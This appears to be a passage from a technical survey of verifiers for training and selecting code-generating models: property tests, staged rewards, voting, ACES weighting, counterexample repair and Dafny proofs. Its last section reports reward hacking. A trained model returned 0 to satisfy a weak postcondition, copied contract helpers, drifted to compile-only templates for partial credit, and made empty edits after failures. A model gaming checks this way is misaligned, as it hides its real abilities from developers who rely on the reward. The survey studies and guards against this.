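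The time spent on testing depends on how long each program takes to run and how many inputs it runs on. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained diffusion models, which refine a whole program at once rather than writing it from left to right. When they replaced test execution with a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, the time per rollout fell from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. Running tests therefore took up a fairly small part of the rollout time, though a property test with 100 inputs could easily take longer than a few unit tests. If any failure means a reward of zero, the test can stop at the first one, so bad programs can often be rejected quickly, while correct programs always have to run on every input. Shrinking a counterexample helps a person fix a bug but doesn't change a pass/fail reward, so a training run can skip it.

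### What a false acceptance does to the group

Suppose the model samples eight programs for one task. Two are correct and pass the check, three are wrong but also pass, and the other three fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing program gets an advantage of +0.77, whether or not it is correct, and each failing one gets −1.29. Three of the five passing programs are wrong, so they receive 60% of the total positive advantage.

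Stronger properties would reject more of them:

| Wrong programs accepted | Advantage of accepted programs | Advantage of rejected programs | Share of positive advantage going to correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 40% |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 67% |
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 100% |

If the check rejects only the six wrong programs, the two correct ones get +1.73 each and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. If a false property makes the check also reject one of the correct programs, the other correct program gets +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong programs.

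*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for the combined effect of both errors. Let $\delta_{FP}$ be the share of wrong programs that the check accepts and $\delta_{FN}$ the share of correct programs that it rejects. The gap between the average advantage of a correct program and that of a wrong one is

$$\frac{1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group above, the weak check accepts half of the wrong programs, so the gap is 0.5/0.484, or about 1.03. A perfect check gives 1/0.433, or about 2.31. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, the numerator is negative and the model learns to avoid correct programs, as it would with the false reversal rule for `dedupe`.

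False rejections and false acceptances are not equally harmful in practice. Gupta and Joshi report code-generation experiments in which researchers flipped rewards at random while holding the numerator at 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with no errors. Real checks may lead to worse results because their false acceptances aren't random. A weak property accepts the same kind of wrong program every time, so the model can learn to write more programs of that kind.

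### Groups that carry no signal

A stronger check also passes fewer programs, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, all K rollouts pass with probability p^K and all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that the group carries any signal is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K.$$

With groups of eight, 99% of groups carry a signal at p = 0.5 and 34% do at p = 0.05. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to pick tasks of medium difficulty, because at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

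Strengthening a check can raise or lower the chance of a signal. On an easy task where 98% of programs pass a weak unit test but only 60% are correct, properties that catch all the wrong programs raise the chance from 15% to 98%. On a hard task where 20% pass the weak test and 2% are correct, the same change lowers it from 83% to 15%. The stronger check is still the better choice on the hard task, because nine out of ten programs that the weak test rewards are wrong.

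The formula has to use each task's own pass rate. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. About a quarter of the answers passed, and with that average the formula predicts that 9–10% of groups will carry no signal. The real figure was 65–67%. Difficulty varies between tasks, and a model that nearly always fails on some and nearly always succeeds on others produces many groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. The checker's errors also clustered within groups, so eight answers gave only about as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent answers would. Xin could not tell how much of this clustering came from shared difficulty and how much from answers written in the same form.

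The proportion of useless groups can also grow during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which it peaked at 85%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups, which keeps them from taking up room in an update but does not help the model with the tasks they came from.

### Partial credit

An obvious remedy is to reward partly correct programs, most simply by setting the reward to the fraction of properties a program satisfies. Programs B, C and D each break one of the three `dedupe` properties, so each gets 2/3, while program A gets 1. In a group of these four, the change has no effect because GRPO's normalization still gives A an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, exactly as with a reward of 1 or 0.

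Partial credit matters when no program earns the full reward. If we replace A with a program that crashes on every input and earns 0, an all-or-nothing reward gives all four programs 0, and the model learns nothing. The fractional reward gives B, C and D +0.58 each and the crashing program −1.73. The model learns not to crash, but it also learns to return an empty list, as B always does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared an all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of tests passed. They used unit tests rather than properties, and trained three models with each reward, keeping everything else the same. In their main setup, the fractional reward sped up early learning but brought no reliable gain by the end of training. The first model solved 40.9% of test problems on the first attempt with the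 fractional reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Given sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 55.6% with the fractional reward and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 44.2% on the first attempt with the fractional reward and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward.

To find out why, they took 392 tasks from early in training on which no rollout had passed every test. Partial credit should help most on these tasks, yet an update based on the fraction of tests passed barely changed the probability of a known correct solution. In 57.4% of the tasks, the update reinforced a program with the wrong approach while penalizing one that needed only a small repair. A language model classified the programs, so the percentage is approximate. One task was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A brute-force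 program that built one enormous product and divided it passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. A program with a better method but a logical slip failed the tests and got a lower reward.

Giving harder tests more weight didn't fix the problem, and neither did starting with fractional rewards and switching to all-or-nothing rewards after a third of the training. Properties might do somewhat better, since each one covers a separate requirement, but the reward for B's empty list suggests they have the same weakness.

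Staged credit instead rewards a program for how far it gets. In the compile-repair study by Li and colleagues, a patch scored 0 if the code still failed to compile, 0.5 if it compiled, and 1 if a judging model also rated it equivalent to the developer's repair. About 30% of rollouts scored 0.5, which gave GRPO differences in reward to learn from while full repairs were rare. Removing the middle stage made the model worse at managing its long repair sessions and at stopping at the right time. When only compiling was rewarded, the compile rate rose sharply and then fell back, and correct repairs did not increase.

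Ouyang and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded one of their models only for code that parsed. It solved 7.3% of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with 14.9% for the same model trained on test execution. Training with the static analyser, which also flags faults such as undefined names, gave a slightly better result than execution, at 15.5%. Rewards for low stages seem safe only when higher stages earn much more and the model can reach them. In training on Dafny contracts, a model exploited staged credit outright.

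Another option is to base the reward only on failed checks. If a property is correct, a program that violates it must be wrong, but a program that satisfies it may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues found the same imbalance in a weaker signal. They had no known answers, so they scored each program by the fraction of inputs on which its output matched the most common one in its group. Programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong over 91% of the time, but programs with a perfect score were still wrong 44% of the time for one model and 52% for the other.

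Ordinary GRPO on these scores raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench only from 26.0% to 27.8%, and its accuracy with sixteen attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. Xu and colleagues then ignored the top half of each group, penalized low scorers in the bottom half, and limited how random the model's choices could become, which raised the two figures to 36.7% and 46.3%. The limit was necessary because a simpler method that only penalized low scorers eventually made the model collapse. These experiments did not use properties, but the idea should suit a set of properties that is true but known to be weak.

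### Option-GRPO: a reward built from type annotations

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) combined property tests with staged credit to teach 12 Python packages to Qwen3-32B without any human-written tests or examples. The model barely knew the packages to begin with. It correctly completed an average of 10.5% of their class and function names, compared with 91.5% for the popular library NumPy.

A program generates the tests from each library's source code. For every public function, it reads the input and output types and builds a few minimal valid inputs. It then writes tests to check that the output has the declared type and a plausible size, and that running the code twice gives the same result. It adds edge cases, such as empty inputs, and any assertions already in the function's code. This yields four tests per function on average, or 7,484 in total.

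The properties are mostly weak and are checked on very few inputs, and the published procedure includes no random sampling. In one example, the program must filter a three-row table, and the test checks that the result has at most three rows. A program passes even if it ignores the filter condition and returns the whole table, or if it returns an empty table.

The tests form the top rung of a reward ladder:

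| Reward | How far the program gets |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | it does not parse |
| 0.1 | it parses, but an import fails |
| 0.3 | it crashes while running |
| 0.5 | it runs but returns nothing |
| 0.7 | its output has the expected type |
| 1.0 | it passes the property tests |

Later phases of training add a bonus for concise, idiomatic code and a smaller one for matching the output of other rollouts in the group. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that such agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

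Most of Kadam's method concerns how the model writes programs. It searches a library's code for chains of two to four calls in which each function's output type fits the next one's input. The model can choose such a chain, called an option, as a single action, and while the option is active it can call only functions that fit the chain. Training moves from single calls to chains, then full programs, with 16 rollouts per step for 30,000 steps. Each program takes 1.8 seconds to run on average, with a limit of 30 seconds. Running the 480,000 programs for one library one at a time would take ten days, so they have to run in parallel to fit into about 80 hours of training on eight GPUs.

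| Training | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| GRPO with the ladder | 52.7% |
| The same with a curriculum and the bonuses | 55.4% |
| Full method, with options as well | 61.4% |

The full method improves on plain GRPO by 8.7 points. The hierarchy of options accounts for 6.0 of those points, measured with the curriculum and reward schedule held fixed, and the curriculum and bonuses together account for the rest. The gain over plain GRPO varies between libraries, from 0.7 points on MCP Python, where few calls fit together, to 13.0 on Daft, a library for data tables.

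The rise from 28.5% to 52.7% is a better indication of the reward's value. Because the same kind of property test produced both the reward and the score, Kadam also tested the models on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials and documentation, comparing the outputs with those of reference code. The untrained model solved 21.4% of the tasks, plain GRPO 43.6% and the full method 51.8%. Training with the ladder therefore also improved results on tasks that weren't scored by property tests, even though the tests at the top of the ladder were weak.

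Kadam then audited the tests by comparing the outputs of 9,509 solutions that had passed them with the reference outputs. The outputs agreed in 91.2% of cases overall, with 95.4% agreement for single calls, 88.5% for short chains, and only 76.6% for full programs. Almost a quarter of the full programs that earned full marks therefore gave a different output from the reference, and GRPO treated them the same as the rest. This is roughly what one would expect from tests based on types, which constrain a single call fairly well but do little to check whether a whole program does what it is meant to do.

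In an ablation in the appendix, the score was 61.4% with the full reward and 34.2% with a binary reward. The binary version dropped the ladder of staged credit and both bonuses at once, so the 27-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them. The ladder probably accounts for much of it, because plain GRPO reached 52.7% with the ladder but without the bonuses or the options.

That would be a much larger benefit than Li and colleagues found from rewarding the fraction of unit tests passed. One possible reason is that every correct program has to parse, import its libraries and run, so each rung is a step towards a correct answer, whereas passing 84% of the tests with the wrong algorithm may not be. Even so, it is odd that the binary reward added so little to a model that could already solve 28.5% of the tasks.

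Kadam's results can't show whether property tests make a better reward than unit tests, because no model in the study was trained on unit tests. The comparison includes CodeRL, PPO-Coder and StepCoder, earlier methods that normally train on unit tests, but Kadam replaced their tests with the ladder.

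## Choosing among candidate programs with property checks

The checks that reward rollouts during training can also improve the output of a finished model. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n programs for a task, and a check determines which one to return. A bad check can select a bad program, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Developers also build training data by sampling programs and keeping only those that pass.

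### The procedure

Suppose nobody has thought of P3, so the check for `dedupe` consists of P1 and P2. The model samples ten programs, of which four behave like the correct program A, one like B, three like C and two like D. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run all ten programs on the same generated lists and test both properties.
2. Discard every program that breaks a property. P2 removes B and P1 removes the two like D, which leaves four correct programs and three that sort.
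3. Compare the survivors' outputs. On [2, 1], the correct programs return [2, 1] and the others return [1, 2].
4. Return a program from the largest group that agrees, which here is a correct one.

The vote in the last step could easily have chosen a program that sorts, for example if there had been three correct programs and four that sort. Checking P3 would have removed the sorting programs before the vote.

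Sometimes no candidate program survives the checks, and the system needs a fallback. Galanti and colleagues (discussed below) return the program that the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. With a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, they needed this fallback on 77.8% of tasks with one sample per task and 38.9% with 50.

### The limit set by false acceptances

Let p be the share of sampled programs that are correct and f the share of wrong programs that the check accepts. Assume for now that every correct program passes. A sample is then correct and passes with probability p, or is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. A randomly chosen survivor is therefore correct with probability

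$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Drawing more samples doesn't make a program that passes the check more likely to be correct. If 30% of sampled programs are correct and all of those pass, but 20% of incorrect programs also pass, then a passing program is correct 68% of the time, whether the model draws ten programs or ten thousand. Extra samples only raise the chance that at least one program passes, which is already 99.7% with ten samples. A stronger check that passes only 5% of incorrect programs raises the 68% to 90%.

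| Share of samples that are correct | f = 0.2 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 30% | 68% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |

Hard tasks need much stronger checks than easy ones. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the example tests that come with contest problems. On medium problems, 33.2% of one model's programs passed the examples and 17.5% passed the hidden tests, so about half of the programs that passed the examples were correct. On hard problems the figures were 18.1% and 1.1%, so only about one in sixteen was correct. The examples accepted a similar share of wrong programs on medium and hard problems (19% and 17%), so the difference arose because the model solved far fewer of the hard problems.

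Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models also produce more false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, partly because each extra sample on a task the model can't solve is another chance for a wrong program to be accepted. If each wrong program has a 5% chance of being accepted (f = 0.05), a hundred samples will include at least one false acceptance 99.4% of the time.

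The limit can still be high enough to be useful. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) compared eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. They used some of each benchmark's tests to choose among the attempts and separate tests to score the result. The smaller model solved 62.7% of BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many Python libraries, and the larger one solved 56.6%. The smaller model was also ahead on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and about level on two other benchmarks.

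Checks also reject correct programs, and unit tests make both kinds of error, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns. If the check rejects a fraction r of correct programs, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)f}.$$

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, rejecting a fifth of the correct programs lowers the chance that a passing program is correct only from 90% to 87%, and drawing more samples replaces the programs lost. A strict check therefore harms best-of-n much less than a lenient one. The exception is a false property that rejects every correct program, such as the reversal rule for `dedupe`, because any program that passes it is wrong. When r + f is greater than 1, using the check is worse than picking a program at random, and GRPO pushes the model away from correct programs.

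### Voting, and what happens when samples share a mistake

These formulas assume the system picks a survivor at random. Voting can do better, because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones often fail in different ways. In CodeT, an early voting method that Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes unit tests as well as programs. CodeT favours large groups of programs that pass the same tests, especially if they pass many.

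Voting fails when the samples share a mistake. Suppose half of all samples for `dedupe` sort the output, 30% are correct, and the rest are wrong in various ways. The sorting programs will usually win the vote, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. A correct answer can also lose because it is rare. *Large Language Monkeys* drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many of the problems, correct answers appeared but were rare.

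A program that sorts its output fails P3 no matter how many candidates do the same. This is the main advantage of a property over a vote, but it disappears if whoever wrote the property made the same mistake. A model that misinterprets `dedupe` as a function that should sort its output may well write a property that requires sorted output.

### Finding inputs on which programs differ

Voting also needs inputs on which correct and incorrect programs give different outputs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a voting rule that works without known correct outputs. On each input, every program that gives the most common output gets a point, and the program with the most points is selected. On USACO, a set of olympiad problems, voting with 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs worked much better than voting with 64 random ones.

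They then trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. Given a problem and the two programs, the model runs code over several turns and writes an input generator. The reward is −1 if the generated input is invalid, 0 if the programs' outputs match, and 1 if they differ. To choose among candidates, the system repeatedly picks a random pair, prompts the model for an input on which their outputs differ, and adds that input to the vote. The table shows results for 64 candidates from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 512 inputs per problem.

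| Benchmark | One sample | Random inputs | Trained input search |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The trained search beat random inputs on all five benchmarks, although its lead on OJBench was under a point. It also found incorrect programs that the benchmarks had accepted. In one problem, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list and score their difference, aiming for the highest total. Two programs that had passed every official test gave totals of 159 and 167 on the same seven numbers. The total of 167 is impossible, because that program paired numbers that were not neighbours.

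In that case a person could work out which program was wrong. The voting rule picks the majority output, so a better input doesn't help when most samples share the mistake. For `dedupe`, A and C give different outputs on [2, 1], but C still wins the vote if more samples sort the list.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that groups candidate programs by behaviour and returns one from the largest group. It first discards programs that fail the examples in the problem statement. CrossHair then runs pairs of the remaining programs on symbols instead of concrete values, and a solver looks for a valid input on which their results differ. If the search finds none within its time limit of about 15 seconds, the two programs go into the same group.

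One of the problems allowed lists of 1 to 13 numbers, each from −9 to 9. The solver found an input, [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. The ten sampled programs formed four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct. Restricting the search to valid inputs matters because two correct programs may differ on inputs that the task rules out. A generator needs a precondition for the same reason.

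With ten samples, Cho and colleagues' method raised average accuracy across seven models from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. CodeT averaged 79.3% and 61.1%. Without the filter on known examples, the method lost 4.4 and 4.0 points and fell slightly below CodeT, so the symbolic analysis alone doesn't account for the lead.

The same experiment shows how a check from outside the model limits shared mistakes. Filtering with a few known answers cut the number of cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench. A true property should help in the same way.

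### Weighting checks that may be wrong

When a model writes hundreds of tests, some have wrong answers, but counting passes gives every test the same weight. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each test by how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones. For test j, let $\delta_j$ be its pass rate among correct programs minus its pass rate among wrong ones. A test that every program passes has $\delta_j = 0$ and cannot help choose among them, even if it is correct. If $\delta_j$ is negative, wrong programs pass the test more often than correct ones.

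Nobody knows $\delta_j$ in advance, so ACES estimates it from the other tests. It sets test j aside, ranks the programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass, and calculates the chance that a program passing test j ranks above one failing it. Ties count as half. Call this chance $\mathrm{AUC}_j$. If p is the share of correct programs, $s_j$ the share that pass test j, and $A_j$ the chance that the remaining tests rank a correct program above a wrong one, then

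$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AUC}_j]-\tfrac12=\frac{p(1-p)}{s_j(1-s_j)}\left(A_j-\tfrac12\right)\delta_j.$$

If the remaining tests rank programs better than chance, $A_j$ is above one half and the left side has the same sign as $\delta_j$. The simpler version of ACES weights each test by the left side times $s_j(1-s_j)$, or by zero if that product is negative. If the remaining tests are worse than chance, the sign flips and the method favours misleading tests. A second version adjusts the weights repeatedly, which can sometimes correct poor initial weights.

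On HumanEval, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a single sample was correct 68.4% of the time. Counting passes raised this to 80.5%, and the two versions of ACES reached 82.9% and 84.2%. On a harder set of LeetCode problems with three newer models, counting passes did worse than a single sample for two of them. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, it lowered accuracy from 20.7% to 17.1%, while the simpler version of ACES raised it to 25.0%. The simpler version beat both a single sample and counting passes for all three models. The version that adjusts its weights repeatedly was less reliable and did worse than counting passes for one model.

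ACES would be a poor way to weight a few complementary properties. Take programs A to D and properties P1 to P3. Without P1, A and D tie for first place because both satisfy P2 and P3, and B and C rank below them. D is the only program that fails P1, so $\mathrm{AUC}_1$ is 1/6. P2 and P3 have the same AUC, and all three properties get zero weight, although counting passes puts A first. The formula assumes that test results are independent among correct programs and, separately, among wrong ones. That assumption fails here because each wrong program breaks exactly one property. The method is much better suited to large sets of overlapping tests.

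### Where the correct programs get lost

Galanti and colleagues also studied why selection fails when a model has to write its own tests. They drew up to 500 programs per task from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and chose among them with CodeT. They then calculated how well a perfect selector could do with the same test results. Even a perfect selector can't separate two programs that pass and fail the same tests, so when it misses a correct program, the tests are the cause. On the remaining tasks, none of the sampled programs was correct.

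| Benchmark | Solved | Lost through poor use of the tests | Lost through weak tests | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

A weighting method like ACES can recover only the losses from poor use of the tests. The losses from weak tests are larger on three of the four benchmarks, and more than twice as large on BigCodeBench. Stronger properties could reduce these losses, since a property can reject behaviour that none of the tests covered. Using a bigger, 32-billion-parameter model to write the tests made little difference, changing CodeT's accuracy by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+.

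On LiveCodeBench, most failures occurred because none of the sampled programs was correct, so using checks to choose among them cannot fix those failures. However, a failed check can help a model repair its program.

### Repairing a program with a counterexample

The system that He and colleagues built, Property-Generated Solver, repairs one program instead of choosing among many. Their motivating example is a function that lists a number's prime factors, so 12 should give [2, 2, 3]. A model that forgets repeated factors may return [2, 3] and also write a unit test that expects [2, 3]. The property that the factors multiply to the original number exposes the error, because 2 × 3 is 6. (Their example check also requires the factors to be in order. It is still weak, since a program that returns [12] satisfies both conditions.)

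The system uses a language model in two roles, a Generator that writes the program and a Tester that checks it. The Tester writes up to five properties and turns them into code. It discards any property that rejects a known correct answer from the task's examples, and it prefers properties that catch wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program. It then writes an input generator and uses it to produce 20 inputs.

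If the program fails, the Generator gets one failing input, the program's output and the property it broke, and tries again. The cycle runs for at most five rounds. He and colleagues argue that properties keep the check independent of the program's mistakes, but their prompt for writing properties also includes the candidate program, so some of its mistakes could carry over into the properties.

They tested three models against direct prompting, step-by-step prompting and six methods that use tests or debugging, including CodeT. Not every method ran on every benchmark. The table gives the share of problems solved.

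| Model | Benchmark | Direct prompting | Best other method | Property feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | HumanEval | 76.2% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | MBPP | 56.8% | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval | 87.8% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP | 59.4% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 31.8% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
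| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | HumanEval | 93.3% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | MBPP | 63.8% | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | LiveCodeBench | 64.4% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

Property feedback scored highest in all nine comparisons, by 1.3 to 6.8 points. The paper's headline gains of 23.1% to 37.3% look much larger because they are relative improvements on problems that are hard to solve with direct prompting. Repair rates sometimes differ more clearly. On MBPP, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model fixed 48.1% of its initially wrong programs with property feedback and 29.3% with the best alternative.

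To isolate the effect of the properties, He and colleagues looked at LiveCodeBench problems that the model failed at first but could solve with feedback from the hidden tests. The model fixed 46.6% of them with feedback from the example tests alone, and 75.9% when properties were added. Checks were also easier to write than programs. On hard problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote accurate checks 48.9% of the time but correct programs only 1.1% of the time. Because about half of these checks were inaccurate, it matters that the system tests them before use.

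The choice of counterexample had a surprisingly large effect. On LiveCodeBench, the distilled model solved 74.5% of problems when it saw the shortest failing input, 72.1% with one of median length and 71.5% with the longest. The best competing method, which asks the model to explain and debug its own code, solved 72.5%, so property feedback was ahead only with the shortest inputs. Choosing inputs that ran the most code, a common aim in software testing, gave 72.1%, perhaps because the model is worse at tracing long executions.

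Shrinking failing inputs, which a training run can skip, could therefore help with repair. Property-Generated Solver only picks the shortest failing input among those it has already tried. A tool like Hypothesis would then simplify that input, which might give the model an even clearer example of the bug.

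## Training against contracts that are proved

Testing finds a bug only if a generator produces an input that triggers it, whereas a proof covers every input that the precondition allows. A training run can therefore give a reward of 1 for a proved program and 0 for anything else. But models rarely produce a proof at first, and a proof against a weak contract is little evidence that the program is correct.

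### From code and contract to a proof task

This Dafny method adds up the first n odd numbers. Its postcondition, marked `ensures`, states that the total is n².

```dafny
method SumOdd(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  var k := 0;
  s := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant s == k * k
  {
    s := s + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny can't run the loop for every n, so it reasons about one pass at a time. It turns the code, contract and invariants into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all hold:

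- Before the loop, k and s are both 0, so k ≤ n and s = k².
- If s = k² before a pass, then s = k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² after it, and k + 1 is still at most n because the pass only happens when k < n.
- When the loop stops, k ≤ n but not k < n, so k = n and s = n².
- The loop does stop, because n − k shrinks on every pass and can't go below 0.

A program called an SMT solver then tries to prove each one automatically. The second invariant is there only to help the solver. Without that line, the method would still compute n², but Dafny would reject it because Dafny relies only on the invariants for information about s after the loop.

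Verus does the same for programs in Rust, while Lean automates less of the work. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf models proved 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Dafny figure counts every task that at least one of several models proved, and the best single model proved 67.5%.

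### The given contract and the intended one

Tan separates the contract that the verifier sees, $\varphi_{\text{given}}$, from the one that would express what the task is really asking for, $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$. For a program $a$, verification establishes only that

$$\text{verified}(a)\;\Rightarrow\; a\models\varphi_{\text{given}},$$

where $a\models\varphi$ means that $a$ satisfies $\varphi$ on every allowed input.

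Proving that code meets its contract prevents false acceptances caused by untested inputs, such as accepting the version of `dedupe` that fails only on large integers, but incorrect code can still satisfy a weak contract.

The reward also becomes harder to earn. A model has to write the invariants as well as the code, and a correct program with a missing invariant gets the same 0 as a wrong one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a success for GRPO to learn from. Checking the proofs also takes time. Tan's first training run called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times, and a proof that runs out of time counts as a failure.

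### A model that learned to satisfy weak contracts

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks adapted from programming contests and held back another 265 for validation. Each task had an English description, a contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. The model wrote eight programs per task. A program earned 1.0 if Dafny proved it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. To prevent cheating, the reward function compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals and rejected commands such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

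The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539 while the training reward had reached 0.752, which suggests overfitting. Programs earned 0.1 for compiling alone, so the mean reward can overstate the share of programs proved. A mean of 0.581 could mean that anywhere from 53.4% to 58.1% were proved, and the starting mean of 0.022 was possible with none proved.

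Tan then read the programs logged for five validation tasks during training. They had become short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote `result := 0`. Another task was to compute the area remaining on a farm. Its contract included a helper function that computed a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's output, so the model called the helper. Tan also describes the model drifting towards templates that compiled but were not proved, which earned the 0.1 reward.

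Only the cowbell program is a false acceptance. The farm program is correct on every input, but it calls a helper in the contract that already computes the answer, so rewarding it teaches the model very little. Dafny allows a helper to be marked "ghost", so that contracts may use it but running code may not. Marking this helper as ghost would block the call, although the model could still copy its formula.

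Tan's definitions of cheating don't cover either program. A raw pass is any program that Dafny verifies, and the stricter measure adds two conditions:

$$\text{StrictSuccess}=\text{RawPass}\wedge\text{SpecPreserved}\wedge\text{NoForbiddenConstructs}.$$

The hack rate is the share of raw passes that fail this stricter test,

$$\text{HackRate}=\Pr[\text{StrictSuccess}=0\mid\text{RawPass}=1].$$

SpecPreserved requires the model to leave the method's signature, types and contract unchanged. NoForbiddenConstructs rules out commands that make Dafny skip a proof. Returning 0 for the cowbell task meets both conditions and counts as a strict success. The hack rate measures tampering with a contract, which is unnecessary when a constant already satisfies it.

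Five tasks out of 265 are also too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from bad contracts.

### Filtering the contracts, then allowing repairs

For the next run, Tan started with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one on how well the contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how hard the task was. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the benchmark's 677 contest tasks. This suggests that the problems in the logged samples were probably common, although the filter also removed tasks for being too easy.

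| Run | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, original tasks | Mean reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| 7B model, filtered tasks | Mean reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| 30B model, filtered tasks | Share proved within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Several other changes could have contributed to the fall from 0.539 to 0.097, so it can't be used to measure how much the model cheated in the first run. The filtered tasks came from eight sources instead of one, were harder by design, and required answers in a different format. The reward on the training tasks also fell late in the run, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model was getting worse even at the tasks it was training on. Although Tan's summary gives 9.7% as the share of programs proved, a mean reward of 0.097 could come entirely from programs that compiled but were never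 proved.

The third run used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and allowed up to four attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the next prompt included the task, the latest program and Dafny's error messages. The reward for a proof on attempt t was 0.75^(t−1), or 0.42 on the fourth attempt. Changing the contract or bypassing the verifier carried a penalty of 0.5.

The run ended with 31.1% of validation tasks proved within four attempts, but hardly any of this came from repair. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only 3 after a failure. In more than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the model later produced empty or nearly empty edits. In one, it first wrote a substantial loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't establish, then replaced it with an empty body. Each new prompt showed only the latest program, so it no longer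 included the useful first draft. An empty body that compiled still earned partial credit, which may have encouraged these edits.
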